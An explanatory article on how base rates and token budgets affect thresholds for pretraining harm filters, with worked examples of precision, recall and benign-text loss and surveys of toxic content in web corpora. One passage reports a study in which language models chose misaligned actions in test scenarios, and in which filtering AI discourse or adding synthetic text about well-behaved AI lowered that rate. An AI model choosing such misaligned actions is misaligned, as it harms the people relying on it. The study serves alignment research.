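# Base rates and token budgets in setting thresholds for pretraining harm filters

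## How a pretraining harm filter works and how its errors are counted

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in making a large language model. Developers run a very large body of text through the model, which predicts each next small piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model to improve its predictions. Most of a model's factual knowledge, from dates to laboratory methods, comes from this stage. A pretraining harm filter scores the text for harmful content before training starts and removes whatever scores above a threshold. Removing knowledge from a finished model is harder. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that methods for doing this often leave some of the knowledge in place or damage other abilities.

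Filtering also removes harmless text, because every scorer makes mistakes. Since harmful text is rare, a filter can easily throw out several harmless documents for each harmful one.

A document is one web page, paper or file of code. Software splits each document into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained their models on about 500 billion tokens from 410 million documents, or roughly 1,200 tokens per document. Document lengths vary widely, though. *FLUX* (2026) reports results from a pipeline for preparing web text. On part of a web crawl, its rule against overlong documents removed 5,969 documents containing 1.77 billion tokens, while its rule against very short ones removed 9.0 million documents containing only 0.47 billion. The share of documents a filter removes can therefore differ a good deal from the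 share of tokens it removes, and tokens are what the model trains on.

### From crawl to training run

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a typical pipeline. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Simple rules removed spam, adult sites, pages in languages other than English, and texts that were too short, too long or too repetitive, which left 38.8 billion. Deduplication, the removal of exact copies, near copies and recurring boilerplate, cut that to 9.7 billion. A small classifier scored each page for quality, and the team gave higher-scoring pages more weight in the training mix. The mix contained 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages and the rest mostly from scientific PDFs, code and mathematics.

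A harm filter can run at different points in this pipeline. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) lists a safety classifier after the first rules and before deduplication. O'Brien and colleagues ran their filter last, on a corpus that others had already deduplicated and filtered for quality.

The quality filter does not remove harmful text by itself. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found that documents with high toxicity scores had better text quality than documents with low scores. Models they pretrained on quality-filtered text did better on standard tests but also produced more toxic text.

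### What counts as harmful

The older filters target toxic language, where the harm lies in the wording. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, repeats the usual definition of toxicity as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language" that drives people out of a conversation. The Perspective API, a common tool for scoring toxicity, was trained on comments from online forums.

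Filters for hazardous knowledge have a different target, since a virology paper can be dangerous without containing offensive language. O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology that could help someone build a biological weapon, and Chen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, filtered information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such text shades into ordinary science, so the text most likely to be wrongly removed is near-domain text (benign text close in subject to the filtered content). *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) attributes this to what its classifier learned. Ideally a filter would remove only text that builds a dangerous capability, but the classifier learned to remove text containing knowledge related to that capability.

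A newer idea is to filter text that may shape how a model tends to act. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that a model learns to act treacherously from stories and papers about treacherous AI systems. They removed most discussion of AI from a pretraining corpus, using a word list that flagged 9.30% of the data, and trained a model on the rest. In test scenarios that offered one acceptable and one misaligned action, the filtered model picked the misaligned action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model. A third model did better than both, picking it 9% of the time, after training on all the original text plus about 1% synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems. Each condition had only one training run, so some of these gaps may be chance.

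### Scorers and thresholds

Public information about these filters is incomplete. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight kinds of harm-reducing strategy, from blacklists of web addresses to classifiers. The reports for ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no strategy. Where developers do describe a filter, a scorer gives each document a number and the filter removes documents that score above a threshold, so lowering the threshold removes more text.

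The crudest scorer is a word list. The original version of C4, an early web corpus, dropped every document that contained any word from a list of obscenities. This rule removes a long page for one swear word, so the German filter in *From Data to Device* (2026) removes a document only when its ratio of profane terms exceeds 0.005, or one in two hundred. O'Brien and colleagues built a list of 6,178 technical terms from biology papers and flagged documents that contained at least two of them. Word lists take very little compute, but they ignore context. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical article on suicide prevention that a filter flags because it contains "self-harm".

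A small trained classifier does better because it learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Mendu and colleagues trained one with 149 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to sort pages into safe, toxic and "topical". Topical pages discuss a harmful subject without promoting it. Most of the classifier's false alarms were pages that only reported an act of hate or violence.

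The most expensive option is to give a large language model a written definition of harm and have it judge each document. Chen and colleagues compared several scorers on F1, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1 explained below. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.96 and a much smaller fine-tuned model reached 0.94. They judged Sonnet too expensive to run over a whole corpus and used the small model. They probably lost nothing by doing so, because language models had written the test documents and the ranking did not hold on real pretraining text. When the team combined the prompted classifier with the small one in a two-step filter, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on questions about weapons than a model trained with no filtering.

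A filter can also run a scorer that needs little computation first, then use a more demanding one only on the documents the first doesn't clear. In one version of O'Brien and colleagues' filter, a word list cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents and a classifier examined only the rest. Building and running the whole filter took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The classifier read long documents in chunks and flagged a document if any chunk scored above the threshold, so a long document had more chances to be flagged.

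A threshold value means little without knowing which scorer it applies to. Chen and colleagues chose 0.939. O'Brien and colleagues used 0.0105 in their main filters and 0.5 in a milder one. On the text for the final stage of training, the 0.0105 setting removed 4.96% of documents and the 0.5 setting removed 2.02%.

### The four outcomes

In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000 documents, 20 are harmful under the filter's definition and the other 980 are benign. The filter either removes or keeps each document.

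| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Benign | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

All the basic quantities come from these cells.

| Quantity | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, or base rate (π) | Harmful share of the corpus | 20 / 1,000 = 2% |
| Recall (h) | Share of harmful text that the filter removes | 18 / 20 = 90% |
| False-positive rate (f) | Share of benign text that the filter removes | 49 / 980 = 5% |
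| Precision | Harmful share of the removed text | 18 / 67 ≈ 27% |
| Removed share (s) | Share of the whole corpus that the filter removes | 67 / 1,000 = 6.7% |

The removed share follows from the first three quantities:

s = hπ + f(1 − π)

In this example, the filter removes a fraction 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.067 of the text. The first term is the harmful text removed, and the second is the benign text removed.

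The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. This filter removes only 5% of benign documents, yet 73% of the documents it removes are benign. Accuracy is also unhelpful here, because the filter classifies 949 of the 1,000 documents correctly, while a filter that removed nothing would classify 980 correctly.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

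In the example, F1 is about 0.41. Because a harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, a filter cannot get a high F1 by removing everything. O'Brien and colleagues' word list had a recall of 98%, a precision of 58% and an F1 of 0.73 on a test set of mostly scientific papers. When web documents were added to the test, recall stayed at 98%, but precision fell to 44% and F1 to 0.61. The word list had already flagged all the added documents, so the lower scores describe its performance on hard cases, not on the web at large.

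F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but a developer may care more about one than the other. *DETER* (2026), which uses medical text as its filtering target, reports that the threshold with the best F1 would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus. A model can learn much of the subject from even a few such documents, so *DETER* instead removed a fixed 20% of all tokens, starting with the highest-scoring documents.

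Counting these errors requires knowing which documents are truly harmful, and usually nobody knows. Longpre and colleagues note that "toxic" in their study means only that a classifier gave a document a high score, and that a human reader might disagree.

### Tokens, epochs and loss

Suppose each of the 1,000 documents holds 1,000 tokens, and the developer plans to train on one million tokens. That plan is the token budget (D), the number of tokens the training run processes, repeats included. The unique tokens (U) are the distinct tokens available, each counted once. Before filtering there are a million of them, and the run passes over each one once. The filter leaves 933,000. To fill the same budget, the developer must now show some text twice, and the average number of times the model sees each unique token, the number of epochs (R), becomes

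R = D / U = 1,000,000 / 933,000 ≈ 1.07

Tice and colleagues faced the same kind of shortfall at full scale. Their filter left 453.5 billion unique tokens for a budget of 500 billion, so they made up the difference by resampling the documents they had kept, training for about 1.10 epochs on the filtered data.

Developers do not always use "epoch" this way. *Olmo 3* describes one pass over its 5.93-trillion-token mix as one epoch, but the mix already contains repeats. Its 409 billion tokens of code come from a pool of 137 billion, and its best web pages can appear up to seven times.

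The effect of removing text from a model's training data shows up in the model's loss, the standard measure of how well it predicts text. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, so a probability of one half gives 0.69 and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. The model's loss is the average over many tokens, and lower is better. Perplexity, which Chen and colleagues use for prose and code, is the exponential of the loss. Bits-per-byte, which *Olmo 3* reports, divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes instead of the number of tokens.

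Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and a formula that describes the fall is a scaling law. A common form, from DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model of 2022, is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and the dataset became. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grows, each with diminishing returns. A developer who enlarges only the model soon finds that the third term dominates, and this is why larger models usually get more tokens. The opposite mistake is possible too. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that a model with one billion parameters was hard to improve with more training tokens, perhaps because it lacked the capacity.

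The Chinchilla work also produced a rule of thumb that training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training computation. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) uses this rule when it describes 50 billion tokens as about 2.5 times the optimal amount for a one-billion-parameter model. Developers who want a small model that needs little computation to run train on far more tokens than the rule suggests, and *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) puts modern practice at ten times the Chinchilla amount or more.

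At that rate, a model with 32 billion parameters needs more than six trillion tokens, and the supply of text begins to matter. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the earlier OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters trained on 4, 5 and 6 trillion tokens of the same mix, or 1, 1.2 and 1.5 epochs. Larger models don't always train on more tokens. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 stopped at 5.5 trillion, slightly fewer than the 7-billion-parameter version. But when a developer is already repeating text, as with the largest OLMo 2 model, every benign document that a harm filter removes adds to the repetition.

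The scaling law above treats every token as new, but repeated tokens improve a model less. Anyone who sets a threshold therefore needs to know how many benign tokens it will remove and how much worse the model will be without them.

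## How rarity makes filters remove more benign than harmful text

The removed share, s = hπ + f(1 − π), consists of a harmful amount, hπ, and a benign amount, f(1 − π). Dividing the benign amount by the harmful amount gives the benign text removed per unit of harmful text removed:

benign-to-harmful ratio = f(1 − π) / (hπ)

When harmful text is rare, 1 − π is close to 1 and the ratio of benign to harmful text removed is roughly f/(hπ), so making harmful text ten times rarer makes the ratio ten times larger. The filter removes more benign than harmful text when f exceeds hπ/(1 − π). With a prevalence of 0.1% and a recall of 95%, that limit is about 0.095%, or one benign token in about 1,050.

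Precision comes from the same two amounts:

precision = hπ / (hπ + f(1 − π)) = 1 / (1 + ratio)

Bayes' rule turns the chance that the filter flags a harmful text (recall) into the chance that a flagged text is harmful (precision). People who ignore the base rate tend to treat these as the same number. In *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) point out that prevalence affects precision but not recall or the false-positive rate, since each of those describes only one kind of text. They plot precision against prevalence for a hypothetical classifier with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Bayes' rule gives this classifier a precision of 86% when one item in a hundred is positive, 38% at one in a thousand and 6% at one in ten thousand.

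*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) calculates the same effect for a test of whether a document was in OLMo 2's training data. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test catches 3.8% of the documents that were. If half of the candidate documents were in the training data, 79% of the flagged ones would be correct. That share falls to 17% if 5% of the candidates were in the training data, and to 0.8% if 0.2% were. A harm filter normally has far higher recall, which lowers the ratio of benign to harmful documents removed, but recall can't exceed 100%. Raising it from 50% to 100% halves the ratio at best, while a tenfold drop in the false-positive rate cuts the ratio tenfold.

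### Ten trillion tokens

Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens, of which 0.1%, or 10 billion, are harmful. A filter with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate removes 9.5 billion harmful tokens and about 100 billion benign ones. The table repeats the calculation for other prevalences and false-positive rates, with recall fixed at 95%.

| Prevalence | False-positive rate | Harmful tokens removed | Benign tokens removed | Benign per harmful | Precision | Removed share |
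|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 95 billion | 9.9 billion | 0.10 | 91% | 1.05% |
| 1% | 1% | 95 billion | 99 billion | 1.04 | 49% | 1.94% |
| 1% | 10% | 95 billion | 990 billion | 10.4 | 8.8% | 10.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5 billion | 10 billion | 1.05 | 49% | 0.19% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5 billion | 100 billion | 10.5 | 8.7% | 1.09% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 9.5 billion | 999 billion | 105 | 0.94% | 10.1% |
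| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.95 billion | 10 billion | 10.5 | 8.7% | 0.11% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.95 billion | 100 billion | 105 | 0.94% | 1.01% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.95 billion | 1,000 billion | 1,053 | 0.09% | 10.0% |

A ratio of about 10 to 1 appears three times in this table, but the amount of benign text lost varies greatly. If 1% of the corpus is harmful and the filter removes 10% of benign text, the developer loses more than a trillion benign tokens. The loss falls to 11 billion, or about a thousandth of the corpus, if 0.01% is harmful and the filter removes 0.1% of benign text.

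### The ratio and the removed share

The ratio depends on how large f is compared with π. The removed share depends mostly on f alone, which is easier to see after rearranging its formula:

s = f + π(h − f)

Since h − f is at most 1, the removed share can exceed the false-positive rate by at most π. So once harmful text is rare, making it rarer hardly changes how much text the filter removes. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the removed share in the table falls from 1.94% to 1.09% to 1.01% as prevalence falls, while the ratio of benign to harmful text removed rises from about 1 to 10 to 105.

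So a filter can remove ten times as much benign text as harmful text and still remove only about 1% of the corpus. After filtering, the developer in the main example still has 9.89 trillion tokens. The effect of that loss on the model depends on how much text the developer had to spare.

The ratio of benign to harmful text matters when someone wants to use what the filter removed. At 10 to 1, a reviewer who samples the removed text reads about eleven documents' worth for every harmful document. The ratio matters more in *DETER*, which trains the model to become worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. A benign document in that set would damage the model, so *DETER* draws the set only from the highest-scoring documents, which hold 5% of the corpus's tokens, although its filter removes 20%.

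A developer can measure the share of the corpus that a filter removes, s, by counting, without labelling any text. Measuring precision requires labels, but the removed share sets an upper bound on it. The filter cannot remove more harmful text than the corpus contains, so precision is at most π/s, where π is the harmful share of the corpus. If a filter removes 5% of a corpus in which 0.1% of the text is harmful, at least 98% of what it removes is benign, however good the scorer is.

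The removed share also has a weakness, because it averages over the whole corpus while false positives cluster in near-domain text. Suppose biology makes up 2% of the ten trillion tokens, or 200 billion, and half of the 100 billion benign tokens that the filter removes are biology. The filter then removes 1% of the corpus but a quarter of the biology. A developer who cares about biology should calculate f for biology separately.

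### One step down in threshold

The rows of the table above show better and worse filters at the same recall. A developer who already has a filter can't choose freely among them, because lowering its threshold raises recall and the false-positive rate together. The developer should judge each reduction by the additional text it flags.

Lowering the threshold a little removes a slice of text that the filter used to keep, with scores between the new threshold and the old one. The odds that text in this slice is harmful are

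odds that the slice is harmful = likelihood ratio × π / (1 − π)

The likelihood ratio at a given score is the fraction of harmful text that gets that score divided by the fraction of benign text that gets it. Multiplying this ratio by the prior odds, the ratio of harmful to benign text overall, gives the odds that text with that score is harmful. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the prior odds are 1 to 999, so half the text with a given score is harmful only if harmful text is 999 times as likely as benign text to get that score.

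An invented score distribution shows how the rarity of harmful text affects the last percentage points of recall. The corpus again has ten trillion tokens, and 0.1% of it is harmful.

| Score | Share of all harmful text | Share of all benign text | Likelihood ratio | Harmful tokens | Benign tokens | Benign per harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 60% | 0.01% | 6,000 | 6 billion | 1 billion | 0.17 |
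| 0.7 to 0.9 | 25% | 0.09% | 278 | 2.5 billion | 9 billion | 3.6 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 10% | 0.9% | 11 | 1 billion | 90 billion | 90 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 4% | 9% | 0.44 | 0.4 billion | 899 billion | 2,248 |
| 0 to 0.3 | 1% | 90% | 0.011 | 0.1 billion | 8,991 billion | 89,910 |

A threshold of 0.5 removes the top three bands, which gives a recall of 95%, a false-positive rate of 1% and the earlier ratio of 10.5 benign tokens removed for each harmful one. But lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 removed 90 benign tokens for each additional harmful one, nearly nine times the average. Lowering it further to 0.3 would raise recall to 99%. It would remove another 0.4 billion harmful tokens and 899 billion benign ones, raising the share of all tokens removed from 1.1% to 10.1%.

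Any scorer that works reasonably well gives high scores to text that is plainly about making a weapon and to very little else. At a high threshold, the filter misses harmful text that scores like ordinary text, such as a dangerous step described in passing in a long review article. Catching that text requires lowering the threshold into the range where most ordinary text scores.

A developer can turn this into a rule for choosing the threshold. If removing one harmful token is worth losing up to k benign ones, the developer should lower the threshold only until the likelihood ratio there falls to (1 − π)/(πk), where π is the prevalence of harmful text. With k = 100 and a prevalence of 0.1%, this is about 10, and the 0.5 to 0.7 band just qualifies. If harmful text is ten times rarer, the cutoff rises to about 100 and the same band no longer qualifies, even though the filter hasn't changed.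 The rule is crude because it treats all tokens as equally valuable, and it requires an estimate of prevalence.

*DETER* gives a real example, a classifier that identifies medical documents in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen for their educational value. The strict threshold, used to pick documents to train against, had a precision of 94% and a recall of 51%. The threshold with the best F1 (0.78) had a recall of 85%, which implies a precision of about 72%. The low threshold, used for filtering, had a precision of 45% and a recall of 99%.

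| Step | Medical documents added | Other documents added | Other per medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down to the strict threshold | 51 | 3 | 0.06 |
| On to the best-F1 threshold | 34 | 30 | 0.9 |
| On to the low threshold | 14 | 88 | 6 |

Catching the last 14 medical documents meant removing almost three times as many other documents as catching the first 85 did. And medicine is a common subject, making up about 9% of FineWeb-Edu, judging by the numbers at the low threshold and assuming documents and tokens are roughly interchangeable. For a target with a prevalence of 0.1% and the same error rates, each ratio in the last column would be about a hundred times larger.

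A low threshold can still be useful when it removes more benign than harmful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested a range of thresholds, removing up to half of all tokens in a corpus, and argues that even a poor classifier can make an effective filter if the threshold is low enough. Such a filter removes nearly all of the target text but leaves some text on other subjects, which is enough for a large enough model to learn them. In the same experiments, however, the more aggressive filters made models worse across the board.

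### From test set to corpus

Developers usually report a filter's precision on a labelled test set, which nearly always contains a far higher proportion of harmful text than the corpus does. A random sample of 1,000 documents from a corpus with a prevalence of 0.1% would contain about one harmful document, too few to measure recall, so developers deliberately collect harmful examples for the test set.

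Suppose a test set has 400 harmful and 600 benign documents. A filter flags 380 of the harmful ones and 42 of the benign ones, so recall is 95%, the false-positive rate is 7% and precision is 380/422, or 90%. Far less than 90% of what this filter removes from the corpus will be harmful, because harmful documents are much rarer there than in the test set.

Brabec and Machlica (2018), in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, reweight the test counts to match the real prevalence, π. Their correction multiplies the number of correctly flagged documents by π/π_t and the number of false alarms by (1 − π)/(1 − π_t), where π_t is the prevalence in the test set. Here the 380 correctly flagged documents become 380 × 0.001/0.4 = 0.95, and the 42 false alarms become 42 × 0.999/0.6 = 69.9. Precision in the corpus is 0.95/70.9, or 1.3%.

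The conversion is shorter in odds:

precision odds in the corpus = precision odds in the test set × [π/(1 − π)] / [π_t/(1 − π_t)]

Moving a filter from a test set that is 40% harmful to a corpus that is 0.1% harmful divides the odds that flagged text is harmful by 666. Odds of 9 to 1 in favour become 74 to 1 against, and F1 falls from 0.92 to 0.03.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) tested a ten-keyword filter on 1.7 million online comments, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter caught 33% of the toxic comments with a precision of 58%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. If only 0.1% of the comments were toxic and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 2%, and the filter would remove about 45 harmless comments for each toxic one.

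People rarely check such a conversion against the truth, because that requires correct labels for everything the detector flagged. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) had those labels for the finance example in *Prevalence Determines Precision*. Their detector looked for economic announcements by scanning a stock-index future for sudden price moves, and official calendars showed which detections were real. They ran it on three sets of dates. Precision was 100% where every date had an announcement, 91% where 82% did, and 18.3% where only 10.5% did. For the third set, averaging the first two precisions would have predicted about 95.5%, while Bayes' rule predicted 17.7%.

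The detector had a high false-positive rate, about 36%, but the first set of dates couldn't reveal it because every date had an announcement. Huang and colleagues call validation at high prevalence "close to no evidence" about performance at low prevalence. A good precision score from a test set with few benign documents likewise leaves f almost unknown, and even a small f removes many benign documents from a corpus that is mostly benign.

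The conversion assumes that recall and the false-positive rate are the same in the test set and the corpus, and they may not be. The detector's recall fell from 90% on the first set of dates to about 66% on the last, and the close prediction of 17.7% used the lower figure. A recall of 90% would have given 23%, which is less accurate but still far better than 95.5%. For harm filters, the false-positive rate is the bigger worry. Test sets often have a lot of near-domain text, such as the scientific papers in O'Brien and colleagues' test set, and a filter makes more mistakes on virology papers than on recipes and football reports. Converting from such a test set would overstate how much benign text the filter removes from the web at large, and converting from a test set of easy benign text would understate it.

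Enriched test sets can also make the wrong filter look better. Suppose one filter has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and another has a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On a test set that is 40% harmful, the high-recall filter has the higher F1, 0.94 compared with 0.75. In a corpus with a prevalence of 0.1%, its F1 is only 0.04, compared with 0.46 for the other filter. Brabec and colleagues show the same kind of reversal and recommend plotting F1 against prevalence instead of reporting a single value. A developer who mainly wants recall might still choose the high-recall filter, knowing that it removes about 5% of the corpus instead of 0.2%.

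In 2018, Brabec and Machlica recommended making the test set as similar to the corpus as possible. Two years later, Brabec and colleagues argued against resampling a test set to match the corpus, because discarding examples makes the estimates noisier. They preferred to have enough examples of each kind to measure both error rates well, and to account for prevalence with the formula. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) illustrates why this works. Changing the ratio of positive to negative examples moves the curve of precision against recall, but in a large enough sample it does not move the curve of recall against false-positive rate.

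### Counting documents and counting tokens

These formulas work for documents or for tokens, as long as every quantity uses the same unit. Test results normally count documents, so they understate the loss of benign tokens if the filter wrongly flags long documents more often than short ones.

A classifier that flags a whole document for one high-scoring chunk, as O'Brien and colleagues' did, is more likely to wrongly flag long documents than short ones. Suppose each benign chunk has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others. A one-chunk web page then has a 0.1% chance of removal, and a 30-chunk report has about a 3% chance. If 99% of benign documents are one-chunk pages and 1% are 30-chunk reports, the filter removes 0.13% of benign documents but 0.76% of benign tokens, a share almost six times as large.

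Removing whole documents also removes the benign text in mixed documents. The document classifier in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* labelled 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Even if every label were correct, a filter that removed those documents would have a token-level precision of only about 50%. Prevalence also changes with the unit. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token, but most of those documents would count as non-medical.

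For a token budget, the simplest remedy is to weight each test document by its length when calculating f. Then f is the share of benign tokens that the filter removes.

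## How rare harmful text is and how well filter errors can be measured

The calculations so far took prevalence, recall and the false-positive rate as given, but a developer has to estimate them. The easiest number to get is the share of a corpus that a scorer flags, which depends on all three.

### Toxic pages in three web corpora

Mendu and colleagues made one of the larger attempts to measure how common harmful text is. They used five categories of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as health disinformation), sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm (such as extreme dieting or romanticised suicide). They sampled a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb (a cleaned-up web corpus), and had GPT-4o label all three million as safe, topical or toxic in each category.

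| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Toxic in any category | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Topical in any category | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

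C4's obscenity list probably explains why it has much less sexual content than Common Crawl, but the list did little to reduce content about hate or illegal activities. Topical pages are more common in the two cleaned corpora. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to quality filters that drop shopping sites, leaving a larger share of news, health and law. These topical pages are near-domain text, and FineWeb has almost three of them for every toxic page, so a harm filter has more chances to make mistakes on FineWeb than on the raw crawl.

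To check the prompt, two experts labelled 491 pages by hand. Most were pages that a deliberately over-inclusive prompt had flagged as possibly harmful. GPT-4o's toxic labels had a precision of 87% and a recall of 79%, but both varied widely by category. Precision and recall were 89% and 87% for sexual content, 80% and 57% for ideological harm, and 59% and 83% for self-inflicted harm. The prompt was least precise on self-inflicted harm, which is the largest toxic category in FineWeb, and the recall figure for that category is based on 12 toxic pages.

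The small classifier that Mendu and colleagues trained on these labels scored 88% precision and 81% recall. GPT-4o also labelled the test pages, so those figures measure agreement with GPT-4o's labels, including any mistaken ones. On an outside test of 1,680 short texts from OpenAI, 31% of them harmful, the GPT-4o prompt had 72% precision and 91% recall, and the small classifier had 64% and 84%. Those results imply false-positive rates of about 16% for the prompt and 21% for the classifier. The prompt's false-positive rate must be far lower on ordinary web pages, since it flagged only 4.1% of Common Crawl as toxic.

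### Smaller counts from other surveys

Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, looked for extremist speech in a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open corpus of about three trillion tokens. They gave four language models three definitions of extremism, one from the British government and two from researchers, plus a combined prompt that accepted any of the three. The number of documents identified as extremist varied about sevenfold, from 195 (Gemma 4 with the government's definition) to 1,356 (Llama 3.3 with one of the researchers' definitions).

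With the combined prompt, Gemma 4 flagged 390 documents, and GPT-4o mini also flagged 217 of them. Mattheis, an expert on extremism, read 30 documents that both models had flagged under the separate definitions. She judged ten to be extremist and six to be hate speech. Nikolaev and Mattheis conclude that about 100 of the 200,000 documents, or 0.05%, contain extremism or hate speech. Because she read only 30, the true share among the flagged documents could be anywhere from about a third to 70%. They treat 0.05% as a lower bound because they had no convincing way to look for documents the models had missed.

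In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used a small classifier to rate documents from Dolma 3, the training mix for Olmo 3, on a scale from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). It gave 4.7% of distinct documents a score of 3 or more, which they treated as harmful, and 1.0% a score of 5. Claude Opus 4.6 then re-rated samples of the flagged documents. Of 975 documents that the classifier had scored 5, Claude rated 2.7% severe and 61% benign. Typical false alarms were domain registration records, search-engine spam, chemical safety data sheets and source code. Of 1,000 documents that the classifier had scored 3 or 4, Claude rated 3 severe.

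Together, these figures imply that Claude would rate about 0.04% of the corpus as severe, compared with the classifier's 1.0%. The 0.04% excludes any severe documents that the classifier scored below 3, because Claude did not re-rate those. Minder and colleagues could accept such low precision because their main method adds a short moral comment to flagged documents instead of removing them, and a needless comment on a safety data sheet does little harm.

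The surveys' estimates differ partly because researchers define harm differently. Mendu and colleagues count pornography and fad diets as toxic, and these are much more common than calls for political violence. The rate also depends on the unit of measurement. The documents that Minder and colleagues flagged made up 4.7% of distinct documents but 5.5% of training tokens, which include repeated copies. Rates also vary by corpus, as they do between C4 and Common Crawl.

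The choice of scorer may matter most. When Mendu and colleagues ran their prompt on Gemma 2 instead of GPT-4o, recall on the hand-labelled pages fell from 79% to 23%, and on a small version of DeepSeek-R1 it fell to 3%. A survey using either of these weaker scorers would probably have found much less harmful text. Word lists tend to overcount it. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) searched the training data of Apertus, an open model, for terms from lists of slurs, obscenities and chemical substances. Millions of documents matched, but the most frequent matches were general words that are often harmless.

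### Seven filters on the same text

Stranisci and Hardmeier removed some of these differences by running several filters on the same text. The eight kinds of strategy in their survey of technical reports were:

- using only trusted sources such as Wikipedia
- collecting pages that people had recommended, for example through upvoted links on Reddit
- quality filters
- toxicity classifiers
- word lists and other rules
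- blacklists of web addresses
- human reviewers
- an unspecified "safety policy"

Stranisci and Hardmeier rebuilt seven filters: two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality filters. The quality filters keep documents that resemble either Wikipedia or OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit.

They applied the filters to five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 documents, and looked only at text that names a person with a Wikidata entry. The table gives the share of these mentions that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" is their term for people with origins in formerly colonised countries, and it includes minorities such as African Americans.

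| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscenity list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter (Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
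| Quality filter (OpenWebText) | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

All three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of the sentences in every group. That rate can't be applied to the whole web, because the count left out pornographic pages that name nobody famous.

The classifiers also differed in which sentences they flagged. Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and Dolma's classifier 2,649. Profanity-check flagged nearly all of the sentences that Perspective did, but only 35.8%, or about 950, of those that Dolma's classifier did. If every sentence flagged by either profanity-check or Dolma's classifier is harmful, Dolma's classifier misses at least 31% of the harmful sentences and profanity-check at least 44%. If only the sentences flagged by both are harmful, most of what each of the two flags is harmless. A developer can't tell from the overlap alone which case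 is closer to the truth.

The word lists and toxicity classifiers mostly removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. For profanity-check, the rate was about four times as high for Western women as for Western men. Among Western women, the occupation these filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which isn't one of the most common occupations of Western women in the samples. A developer may want some of these removals, but others look like errors, such as the phrase "married to", which was one of the most frequent matches from the HateBase list.

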